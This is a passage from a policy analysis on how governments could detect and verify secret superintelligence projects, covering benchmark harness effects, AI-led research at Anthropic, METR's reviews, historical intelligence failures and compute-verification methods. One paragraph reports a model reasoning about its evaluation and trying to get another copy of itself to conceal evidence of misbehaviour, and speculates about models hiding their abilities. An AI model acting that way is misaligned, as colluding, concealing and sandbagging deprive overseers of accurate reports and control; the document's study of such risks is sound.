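With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result without those features. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, so a tester who tried only one setting could have badly misjudged its capability.

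OpenAI had noticed the effect earlier. In July it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with solving a longstanding open mathematics problem, did so badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores largely to the harness. Many news outlets then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did this. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, an eightfold improvement instead of a thirteenfold one.

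Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Analysts should use the Standard harness to compare companies, but when they estimate what a secret project could do, they should assume it has the best software its engineers can build. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model without that software would probably underestimate what the model could do.

Even a result of 99.9 per cent is far from evidence of ASI. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, but the players were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. A government could reasonably conclude that it needs another test, because this one was designed to be hard for AI and stopped being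 hard in about six months.

Some errors in testing may be deliberate. METR noticed that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was still easy to spot. If a later model behaved much better, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its intentions instead of changing them. A model that could hide its intentions could presumably also hide its abilities, and a developer that wanted to avoid attention could train it to do so.

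### How much of the research AI does

One speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable defined AGI as a system that could "automate the process of automation". The share of AI research done by AI would indicate how close a system was to that point, but almost all the figures come from AI companies.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led under 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led each piece of work. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude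 has already taken over.

A share of the work is also different from an increase in speed. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI has to affect at least half of the work, including work that people lead. This fits Anthropic's statement to METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers.

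Other internal figures are more dramatic but less reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls and interviews described by The Indian Express, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve only about twice as fast as before. The formula would give almost exactly that doubling if AI made staff 12 times as productive on 55 per cent of the work and did nothing for the rest. The staff may also have overestimated their productivity.

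*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own development more closely. In August it reported that it had not reached the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also considered a figure above two plausible.

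METR calculated from numbers in the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. No one can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A government that read only the public report would not have known how close the decision was.

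METR's own assessment covered a later period, from August to October. Its staff would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and Rodriguez reports their best guess that about 80 per cent of it came from Anthropic's use of AI. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not easily explain why it lasted. METR also says it might have overestimated the acceleration, because the benchmark index it used favours checkable tasks and because Anthropic's earlier progress, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow.

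Faster research need not become an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and co-authors estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. To see what this means, suppose that every improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement k times as large. If k is below 1, the total effect of an improvement that people make is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

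With k at 0.5, the loop doubles the effect of the researchers' work, but each round is smaller than the last and the process fades without them. Rounds get larger only if k is above 1, so a company could be progressing twice as fast and still be well short of a self-sustaining loop. Even so, the warning time might be short, because raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 turns a doubling into a tenfold increase. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it learned more.

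An outsider can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers having to trust METR. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has about 30 staff, gets most of its money from private philanthropies, and receives free computing credits from the major AI companies. So far the best outside evidence of an approaching intelligence explosion depends on one small organisation and the consent of the company it was studying.

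Outsiders can run some experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an AI agent makes research progress more cheaply than a person. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, to make training 1 per cent faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run and found horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

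The human costs are very uncertain, and newer models might do much better. But a government could repeat this experiment with every new release and publish the result without any company's permission. If the horizon rose from a few thousand dollars to a few million, that would be a serious warning that did not depend on a developer's account of itself.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Outsiders can judge an unreleased model, such as the three internal models METR studied at Anthropic, only by what the developer discloses, what someone leaks, or what the model does in the world.

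Disclosure can come months after training. Anthropic finished training the first of the three in July, and METR's report appeared in November. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as it used to be, four months now brings as much improvement as seven or eight months once did, so the same delay becomes more dangerous as research speeds up. Government testing bodies with early access could shorten that delay.

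Companies can also get better performance from a model than their customers can. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, suggests companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. The figure is loose, but Astra's two scores show how much the conditions can affect results even on a single test.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders an unusually detailed look at an unreleased model by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts that the model had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians in other countries can run those checks without trusting OpenAI. The company warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

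The manuscripts are strong evidence that the model is very good at mathematics, at least in the areas they cover. They don't show how many problems it failed to solve, how much compute it used, how much people guided it, or whether it is equally good at anything else. Sol did well at mathematics but poorly on simple games, which is a reason for caution, even if the harness partly caused the poor results.

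OpenAI wanted people to see this work. A secret project could leave its proofs unpublished and use the model for something harder to notice, such as finding weaknesses in software or designing chips. Its government might then carry out a series of successful hacking operations, which a rival would probably attribute to talented hackers. Effects are most informative when no human team could plausibly have produced them, and by then the system may be very powerful.

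### Hiring, silence, security and compute

A developer that believes it is close to ASI may change its behaviour before its models have any visible effect. In a similar case in 1942, about three years before the first nuclear test, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union do the same.

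Inferring secret work from researchers' silence would be harder today. American and British physicists had been publishing freely, so their silence stood out, whereas AI companies already keep their most valuable methods secret for commercial reasons. A sudden silence would be stronger evidence if it came from a university department or a company that normally published its work, though the researchers might just have moved to a start-up.

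Hiring is also ambiguous evidence. A company might recruit heavily for a final push, or stop recruiting because AI was doing the work. A hiring stop would be more suspicious if the company's models kept improving faster, but an outsider would need good information about both hiring and model progress. Job advertisements are public and easy to count, but a company could easily manipulate them.

Tighter security is more directly connected to capability at Anthropic, which has promised stronger protection once it crosses its capability threshold. Observers might therefore be able to infer from guards, vetting and restrictions on visitors that a company had crossed a threshold before it said so. But companies also tighten security after thefts or hacking incidents, and there were several hacking incidents in 2026. McCandlish has said that Anthropic will strengthen its security anyway as its models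 improve.

Redirected compute is probably the most useful of these signs, because a company that moves a large share of its chips from paying customers to AI agents doing research gives up revenue, and must expect the research to be worth more. METR was able to examine Anthropic's spending on AI agents over time, alongside its headcount and training compute. Outsiders without that access might notice only slower service, stricter usage limits or higher prices, which a popular product could also cause. A state-funded project with no customers would not produce even those signs.

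### Which indicators to trust

This table lists the indicators from earliest to latest, though the order would vary between projects. It covers exaggeration and concealment separately because a government looking for a secret project has more reason to worry about concealment.

| Indicator | When it might appear | How hard to exaggerate | How hard to hide | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hiring, silence and tighter security | Months or years before ASI | Easy | Easy one at a time, harder all together | Anyone for some signs, spies for the rest |
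| 2. Compute redirected to research | As AI takes over research tasks | Hard, because it is expensive | Hard to hide from cloud suppliers, easy to hide from others | The developer, its suppliers and governments with legal access |
| 3. AI's share of research | As AI takes over research tasks | Easy, because the developer chooses the definition | Easy | The developer and anyone it tells |
| 4. Speed of improvement between internal models | Once automation starts to accelerate progress | Hard if auditors can rerun the tests | Hard to hide from auditors, easy to hide from others | The developer and its auditors |
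| 5. Results from unreleased models | After a powerful model exists | Hard if others can check them | Easy until the developer uses them openly | Everyone, once they are public |
| 6. Tests of released models | Often months after training | Fairly hard if the tests are secret | Easy, by releasing a weaker model or none | Any customer |

For a government with legal power over a developer, the speed of improvement between internal models is the best single indicator. It increases before an intelligence explosion is far advanced, and inspectors can verify it by running the tests themselves. The share of research led by AI may rise slightly earlier, but it depends too much on how the company defines "led". Spending on research agents would be a useful check on both because invoices record it.

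A rival state has no such access, so it has to rely more on behaviour and espionage. The earliest signs are also the easiest to misread, and the signs that anyone can check arrive late. A middle power can at least test released models as thoroughly as the United States or China can. It would be wise to treat the results as a minimum estimate of the developer's capability and to assume that a stronger model is already in use inside the company.

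## How often the warning would be wrong or late

Most of the projects a government watches will not be close to ASI, so it will have far more chances to raise a false alarm than a correct one. Even an accurate detector could therefore be wrong in most of its warnings. Governments gathering intelligence on secret weapons have also often had the right evidence but misread it or understood it too late.

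### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. For an alarm about a rival's project it is

P(close, given an alarm) = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the prior (the chance that the rival is close to ASI, judged before the alarm), d is the chance that the detector raises an alarm if the rival is close, and f is the chance that it raises one if the rival is not.

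As an invented example, suppose that the rival is close in 2 per cent of assessments (p), and that the detector raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those cases (d) and in 5 per cent of the others (f). In 1,000 assessments, the rival would be close in 20, and the detector would catch 18 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, would be correct.

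A rise from 2 to 27 per cent is still large, and a good reason to investigate. A second alarm of the same quality from an independent source, meaning one that would not make the same mistake for the same reason, would raise the estimate to about 87 per cent. If both reports came from the same engineer, the estimate should stay at 27 per cent. Many real sources are only partly independent. If the second source repeats the first one's alarm 95 per cent of the time when that alarm is right and 50 per cent of the time when it is wrong, the estimate rises only to about 41 per cent.

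The result also depends heavily on the prior:

| Chance before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 39% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% |

Two officials could agree on how good the detector is and still disagree about whether to believe its warning, if they expect ASI at different times. They probably would disagree, because forecasters' dates for ASI differ so much.

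Reducing false alarms would help more than catching every real case. If the detector in the original example caught every real case (d = 100 per cent), an alarm would mean a 29 per cent chance that the rival was close. If its false-alarm rate (f) were cut to 1 per cent instead, the chance would be 65 per cent. False alarms also accumulate. A detector that checked one harmless project every month, with an independent 5 per cent chance of error each time, would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it checked ten such projects every month, it would raise about six false alarms a year.

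A government could estimate f by trying its detector on ordinary commercial projects, but it could not measure d, because nobody has yet built an ASI on which to test the detector.

### The first Soviet atomic test

Past cases can at least show where warning tends to break down. Agencies may fail to collect the information, analysts may misunderstand it, or leaders may ignore what the analysts tell them.

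The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents on the test notes that this was the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. On that record alone, the new alert had less than a 1 per cent chance of being real.

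The Air Force could find out because it had good ways to check. It sent up more planes, and Britain flew its own. The Navy had been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington to look for debris. A private laboratory and the government's laboratory at Los Alamos analysed samples separately. Three independent checks, each only as good as the detector in the invented example, would have raised a 1-in-112 chance to about 98 per cent. The real checks were probably much better, because earthquakes do not produce fresh fission products.

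The forecasts were far worse. In October 1946 the CIA's analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) says their projections became "more precise but less accurate". The analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before the test and again on 20 September. By then, according to Foreign Policy, the CIA's director had already sent President Truman a report of "abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific.

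The analysts had some excellent evidence. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and the shipments implied as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts discounted the calcium because they trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium, and because they believed that Western export controls were working. They also thought that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American bomb project, when the spying had saved them a year or two.

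Intelligence collection was patchy before the test but very good after it, and the worst failure was in analysis. An analyst today could make a similar mistake by assuming that a country short of advanced chips could not be close to ASI, and then explaining away evidence that it was. Theft could also help a rival get there sooner, as it did then.

The successful part of the story is a poorer guide, because the debris came from an event that nothing in nature resembles. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposed red lines for AI development unclear and impossible to monitor.

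Supporters of a detection programme can still cite 1949 as a reason to start early. The United States began building its detection system in 1947, when its analysts thought a Soviet test was years away, and an interim network did not operate routinely until the spring of 1949. If officials had waited for the forecasts to become urgent, they would have had no planes collecting debris that September.

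### Soviet biological weapons

Intelligence collection failed for much longer with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which began in about 1928. Around 1972, as the Soviet Union was signing the treaty that banned such weapons, its leaders approved a new generation of work based on genetic engineering. Nearly 50 research institutes and factories took part under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

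According to a book presentation published by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, each civilian institute had one cover story for the public, about medical or agricultural research, and another for most of its staff, about defence against biological attack. At one institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 had clearance to know that the purpose was offensive. One senior scientist thought that anybody would have guessed, but a guess alone would not have given staff anything definite to report.

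The West had one strong clue, the 1979 escape of anthrax from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the treaty. The breakthrough came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected.

Leaders then moved slowly. Britain and the United States questioned Pasechnik for several months and made their first formal protest, in private, in May 1990. They later hesitated to press Mikhail Gorbachev for fear of weakening him. Boris Yeltsin decreed an end to the programme in April 1992, two and a half years after the defection. The defectors' evidence still has limits. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that managers in the civilian institutes had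 no access to decisions at the top. They could describe the research, but not how the generals meant to use the weapons.

The United States also raised a false alarm about the Soviet Union when the Reagan administration accused it of supplying fungal toxins as weapons, in what became known as the "Yellow Rain" affair. CISSM found that the Soviet programme never produced any. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports historians' view that Soviet officials increased anthrax production partly because they wrongly believed the United States was still making it. American agents had spread false stories that it was, but the available Politburo papers do not mention these stories, so their influence is uncertain.

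This case resembles a secret ASI project quite closely. The work used ordinary laboratories and equipment, could be explained as commercial, and could progress for years without an explosion or other public event. An engineer who defected from an ASI project could probably describe a model's abilities in detail without knowing what the government planned to do with it. The main difference is that the Soviet programme ran for almost two decades in breach of the treaty without giving the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. A state that found an ASI project that late might no longer be able to counter it.

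### India's nuclear tests

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, surprised the US government. Two years earlier, State Department analysts had predicted that India could prepare an underground test without US intelligence noticing. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, policymakers gave the subject low priority, and intelligence reporting on it declined in the 20 months before the test.

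The United States did better in late 1995, when it detected preparations at India's test site. Burr (2013) shows that officials were unsure whether the prime minister had approved a test. They protested anyway, and many observers think this persuaded India to call it off. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) adds that the protest may also have taught India what American satellites could see.

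In March 1998 a new Indian government took office after promising in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons. A CIA paper of 13 April suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent, according to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006). India began nuclear tests on 11 May. It had told American officials to expect a long policy review, limited knowledge of the plan to a few people, and avoided preparations that satellites would easily spot.

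Collection was therefore harder than in 1995, but the satellites were still gathering more images than analysts could read. EurAsian Times reports that one satellite recorded signs of the preparations six hours before the tests, but that the analysts issued no warning because they were not expecting a test. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official review, told reporters that one analyst was regularly assigned to the subject. He thought that both intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed Indian politicians would break a campaign promise, as Western politicians often do. He also doubted that the United States could have stopped the tests even with a warning.

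American analysts knew that India could test a nuclear bomb but misjudged whether it would. ASI presents almost the opposite problem, because several AI companies openly say they intend to build it and the difficulty is telling whether they can. The Indian case still shows how easily people dismiss a stated aim because acting on it seems irrational to them.

Such cases don't show that intelligence usually fails, since failures lead to inquiries and successes often stay secret. US agencies correctly expected Pakistan's tests in the same month that they missed India's. They can also err by suspecting tests that never happened. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) complained that they had taken far too long to resolve a false allegation of a Russian nuclear test the previous autumn.

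### Iraq before the 2003 invasion

Iraq is the best-known false alarm. In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The American-led team that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence had questioned him, but the CIA had not interviewed him before the war. US military intelligence nevertheless circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said. If the analyst in the invented example had treated two such reports as independent, his estimate would have risen from 27 to 87 per cent without any new information.

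The presidential commission that investigated the failure found a subtler error of the same kind. Analysts saw what looked like more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, partly because satellites were photographing those sites more often. A detection programme could easily repeat this error with data centres, because after a first alarm it would look harder at the suspected site and almost certainly find more to worry about.

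Analysts also read the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. In the invented example, a detector's silence should lower the chance that a rival is close from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. But if analysts expect silence whether or not the rival is close, silence cannot reassure them, and they can only become more suspicious. Analysts had some excuse in Iraq's case, because they had badly underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

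Intelligence agencies collected little information on Iraq after UN inspectors left in 1998, and they analysed it poorly. Political leaders also presented the findings to the public with more certainty than the evidence justified. They then went to war although inspectors, who had returned in November 2002, had found no revived nuclear programme.

The Estimate treated aluminium tubes as evidence of uranium enrichment, but the tubes were also suitable for ordinary rockets. Government experts on enrichment had said so and lost the argument. Detecting ASI closely resembles this case in one respect, because AI chips are suitable for both a chatbot and a secret project.

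### DeepSeek's R1

Only one of these cases, the surprise at R1 in January 2025, concerns AI. AI Frontiers quotes the conclusion that US agencies gave no warning. That conclusion was an inference from officials' surprise, but officials can also be surprised when their agencies sent a warning that they did not read.

Secrecy can hardly explain why DeepSeek's R1 came as a surprise. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. In December it published a detailed technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. The report gave the number of chips used and the estimated cost of the final training run. Someone who took these publications seriously could have warned of R1 several weeks before it appeared. Either analysts failed to recognize the evidence, or others failed to heed their warnings, or both. Some Americans had also expected export controls on chips to keep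 Chinese companies further behind, a mistake similar to the misplaced confidence in uranium controls in the 1940s.

DeepSeek's R1 should have been easier to detect than a secret ASI project would be. DeepSeek advertised its progress, and analysts already knew what a reasoning model could do. A secret project might publish nothing, and analysts would have no finished ASI to compare it with. If governments overlooked DeepSeek, they should not be confident of noticing such a project.

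### Whether there would be time

Even a correct warning can come too late. How much time a government has to respond depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to ASI. In a 2014 book that AI Frontiers cites, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a fast takeoff as one lasting "minutes, hours, or days". Scher and colleagues give a range of months to a few years, and others expect no sudden takeoff at all.

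Governments' own speed is easier to measure. In 1949, Truman publicly announced the Soviet test 25 days after it happened, and the United States already had planes in the air and laboratories ready. A slower case might take 11 months, combining the four-month lag before METR reported on Anthropic's internal models with the seven months between Pasechnik's defection and the first formal protest.

The table shows how much of a takeoff would remain after each delay, if the clock started when AI reached human level.

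| Length of takeoff | Left after 25 days | Left after 11 months | What the quicker government could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing new |
| 1 month | About 5 days | Nothing | Telephone the rival, disconnect some sensitive systems |
| 6 months | About 5 months | Nothing | Put inspectors in a domestic laboratory, restrict some exports |
| 1 year | About 11 months | 1 month | Strengthen important networks, start negotiating limits |
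| 3 years | Almost 3 years | About 2 years | Negotiate an agreement and begin to verify it |

A warning issued when AI reached human level would therefore help even a slow government if takeoff lasted years, but would be useless if it lasted days. The 25-day figure is optimistic for ASI because experts in 1949 could settle the question in a laboratory.

Acceleration would make the delay more serious. Suppose the first new generation of AI in a takeoff takes six months to develop, and each later one takes half as long as the last. The takeoff then lasts 12 months, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12. An agency that waited to see two generations before believing the trend would have used nine of those months. After a further 25 days, its government would have about two months left to respond.

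Waiting for better evidence also leaves less time to act. If an independent second report took two months to obtain, officials in a six-month takeoff could wait for it and still have about three months to act, with 87 per cent confidence instead of 27. In a one-month takeoff, they would have to decide whether to act on the first alarm alone.

An alarm six months before AI reached human level would give the quicker government about five months, even if the takeoff lasted only three days. But early signs are ambiguous, and if that raised the false alarm rate in the invented example from 5 to 20 per cent, there would be only about an 8 per cent chance that the rival was close when an alarm sounded. That might be enough to open talks but not to attack.

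## What it would take to confirm a suspicion

Suppose a data centre in a rival state begins to draw an extra 13 MW of power. At about the same time, 10,000 H100 chips disappear from a distributor's records and several experienced AI engineers move to the nearest town. An intelligence agency that noticed this might put the chance of a secret AI project at 30 per cent. To confirm its suspicion, the agency would have to show that the missing chips are in the building and that somebody is using them to develop AI. It would also have to judge how close the resulting model is to ASI. The agency could make some progress alone, but most of the evidence is inside the building, and the agency would need the rival's consent to go in.

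### Looking harder from outside

The agency would start with its own satellites, using them to photograph the cooling equipment, measure heat and watch for deliveries. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The agency should pay equal attention to a few similar data centres that it does not suspect, because any site looks busier when watched more closely, as Iraq's suspected chemical weapons sites did.

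Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START protected this kind of monitoring by authorising each side to use its national technical means and forbidding the other to interfere with them (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). When SALT I was signed in 1972, neither superpower would accept a missile limit it could not check, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. Satellites could count missile silos, so a promise not to blind the satellites or hide the silos made an agreement possible. Under that promise, covering a silo broke the treaty whatever was underneath, so interference was itself suspicious.

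An AI treaty could forbid states to disguise cooling equipment or jam satellites, but this would achieve less than it does in a missile treaty. Counting a country's silos reveals much of what a missile treaty limits, while counting its data centres does not reveal what they compute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no equivalent would reveal a harmful AI system before it did harm.

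Unlike a photograph, intercepted messages and stolen files could show what the building is for. Scher suggests monitoring the communications of people and organisations likely to do such work, and searching financial records for chip rentals and hiring. Genuine training logs would be excellent evidence, but a careful project would keep its important machines off the internet, and a rival that expected spies might plant false files.

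People are the other main source. Baker and colleagues found that developers had publicly named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many technicians and suppliers, who might also notice something. A secret project could employ far fewer people, vet them thoroughly and, like the Soviet biological weapons programme, tell most of them a cover story. It will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

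The agency can recruit agents without anyone's permission, and it can encourage whistleblowers by offering anonymity, money and asylum. The US financial regulator's whistleblower programme pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards also attract false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation.

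A formal whistleblower programme would work better but needs the rival's consent. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, relevant employees would regularly visit a building secured by the inspecting side, because their own phones and computers might not be safe. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody stood out by staying longer. Employees could also read their employer's declaration and say whether it matched their work. Even someone who knew nothing about a secret project might notice that the declaration was false.

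### Asking, and hearing no

Once the agency has some corroboration, its government can ask the rival for an explanation. This doesn't require a treaty, though a standing commission of experts from both sides would make the question seem less like an accusation. The government should ask for things it can check, such as the names of the data centre's customers and the serial numbers of its chips. It should also expect the question to reveal part of what it knows. H100s usually come eight to a server, so a host that wanted to hide 10,000 of them would have to move about 1,250 heavy machines, and the agency should have its satellites watching the loading bays before the government asks.

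If the answer is unconvincing, the government can request an inspection. What a refusal means depends on how often an innocent host would also refuse. Suppose that a host with a secret project refuses 95 per cent of the time. Without an agreement, an innocent host might refuse 60 per cent of the time to protect trade secrets or military work. Under an agreement that made inspections routine, it might refuse only 5 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how much an agreement could add:

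| Situation | Chance of a secret project before the request | Chance after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 30% | 40% |
| Routine inspections | 30% | 89% |

An inspection agreement can help even when the inspected state breaks it. Baker and colleagues write that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume that a state which will not cooperate has something to hide. But a right to inspect helps little if states are reluctant to use it. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

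A host might agree to something less than full access. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the perimeters of former missile factories, weighing and sometimes x-raying vehicles leaving them, but could not go inside. Scher and colleagues think similar monitoring of a data centre's power, heat and network traffic would provide some clues, but not enough reassurance. The host could also switch off the chips while both sides investigated. This would protect its secrets and stop any work at that site, but it could be very expensive and would not affect other sites.

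If the host admits inspectors, they can settle the simplest question with little technology by counting the chips, comparing serial numbers with the distributor's records, and looking for hidden rooms, power cables and generators. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. At home, a government could do the same with a search warrant.

### Six ways to check

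Finding 10,000 chips would still not show what they had been used for. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the operator did the computing it declared, confirming that this work followed the rules, ruling out undeclared work on known chips, and ruling out hidden chips. A cheat will usually exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so a good check on declared work is of little use if nobody is looking for hidden chips.

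They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle complete all four tasks. The table shows how ready they think each layer is. The last column is an inference about what a state could do on its own.

| Layer | What it could show | How ready it is | Use in a national programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Has unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and may require new chips | At home by law, abroad only with consent |
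| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware | At home by law, abroad only with consent |
| Analogue sensors | Whether power use and other measurements leave room for undeclared work | Could fit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems | At home by law, abroad only with consent |
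| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Ready to use, but may fail if staff are few and loyal | Full version at home, rewards and asylum for people abroad |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Simple and well tried, but may fail if staff lie well | At home, and with people who have left the rival state |
| National intelligence | Potentially any kind of violation | Well tried, but of uncertain effectiveness and hard for other countries to check | At home within the law, and abroad without consent |

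At a suspected site abroad, a state acting alone would therefore have national intelligence, parts of two other layers, and none of the hardware checks. What it did have would depend largely on somebody talking or leaving a file unprotected. At home, it could eventually have all six layers. A national programme should probably put most of its technical effort into monitoring domestic developers and rely on intelligence for foreign ones.

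### Checking the work without seeing the model

A developer will not let foreign inspectors copy its model, which may be the most valuable thing it owns. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that would reveal whether a declaration is true and almost nothing else. One such check, combining methods that Baker and colleagues describe, would go as follows:

1. The operator declares what its chips did. It keeps the training code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals.
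2. Network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips, record a random sample of the data that passes through them.
3. The operator brings this material to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers in a room that both sides guard. The inspectors provide and secure the computers so that they can believe the result. The operator controls what leaves the room so that nobody can take the model.
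4. The computers repeat randomly chosen stretches of training, from one saved copy to the next, and check that the results roughly match the originals. They also check that the recorded data fits the declared work.
5. A short answer leaves the room, which could be just "yes" or "no".

The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If the operator had faked 5 per cent of the stretches, and each repeat reliably exposed a fake, 60 random repeats would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. In practice, a clever operator might construct a false history that still passed. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch this, but those tests are incomplete.

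Repeating the declared work cannot rule out other work on the same chips. To detect such work, inspectors would estimate the total computing from power use and subtract what the operator declared. With 10,000 chips, a 10 per cent error could hide the work of 1,000 chips. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, these could perform about 10^24 operations in a month, the limit that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would set for any new training run. Baker and colleagues therefore think devices outside the chips are suitable when a fairly large error is acceptable.

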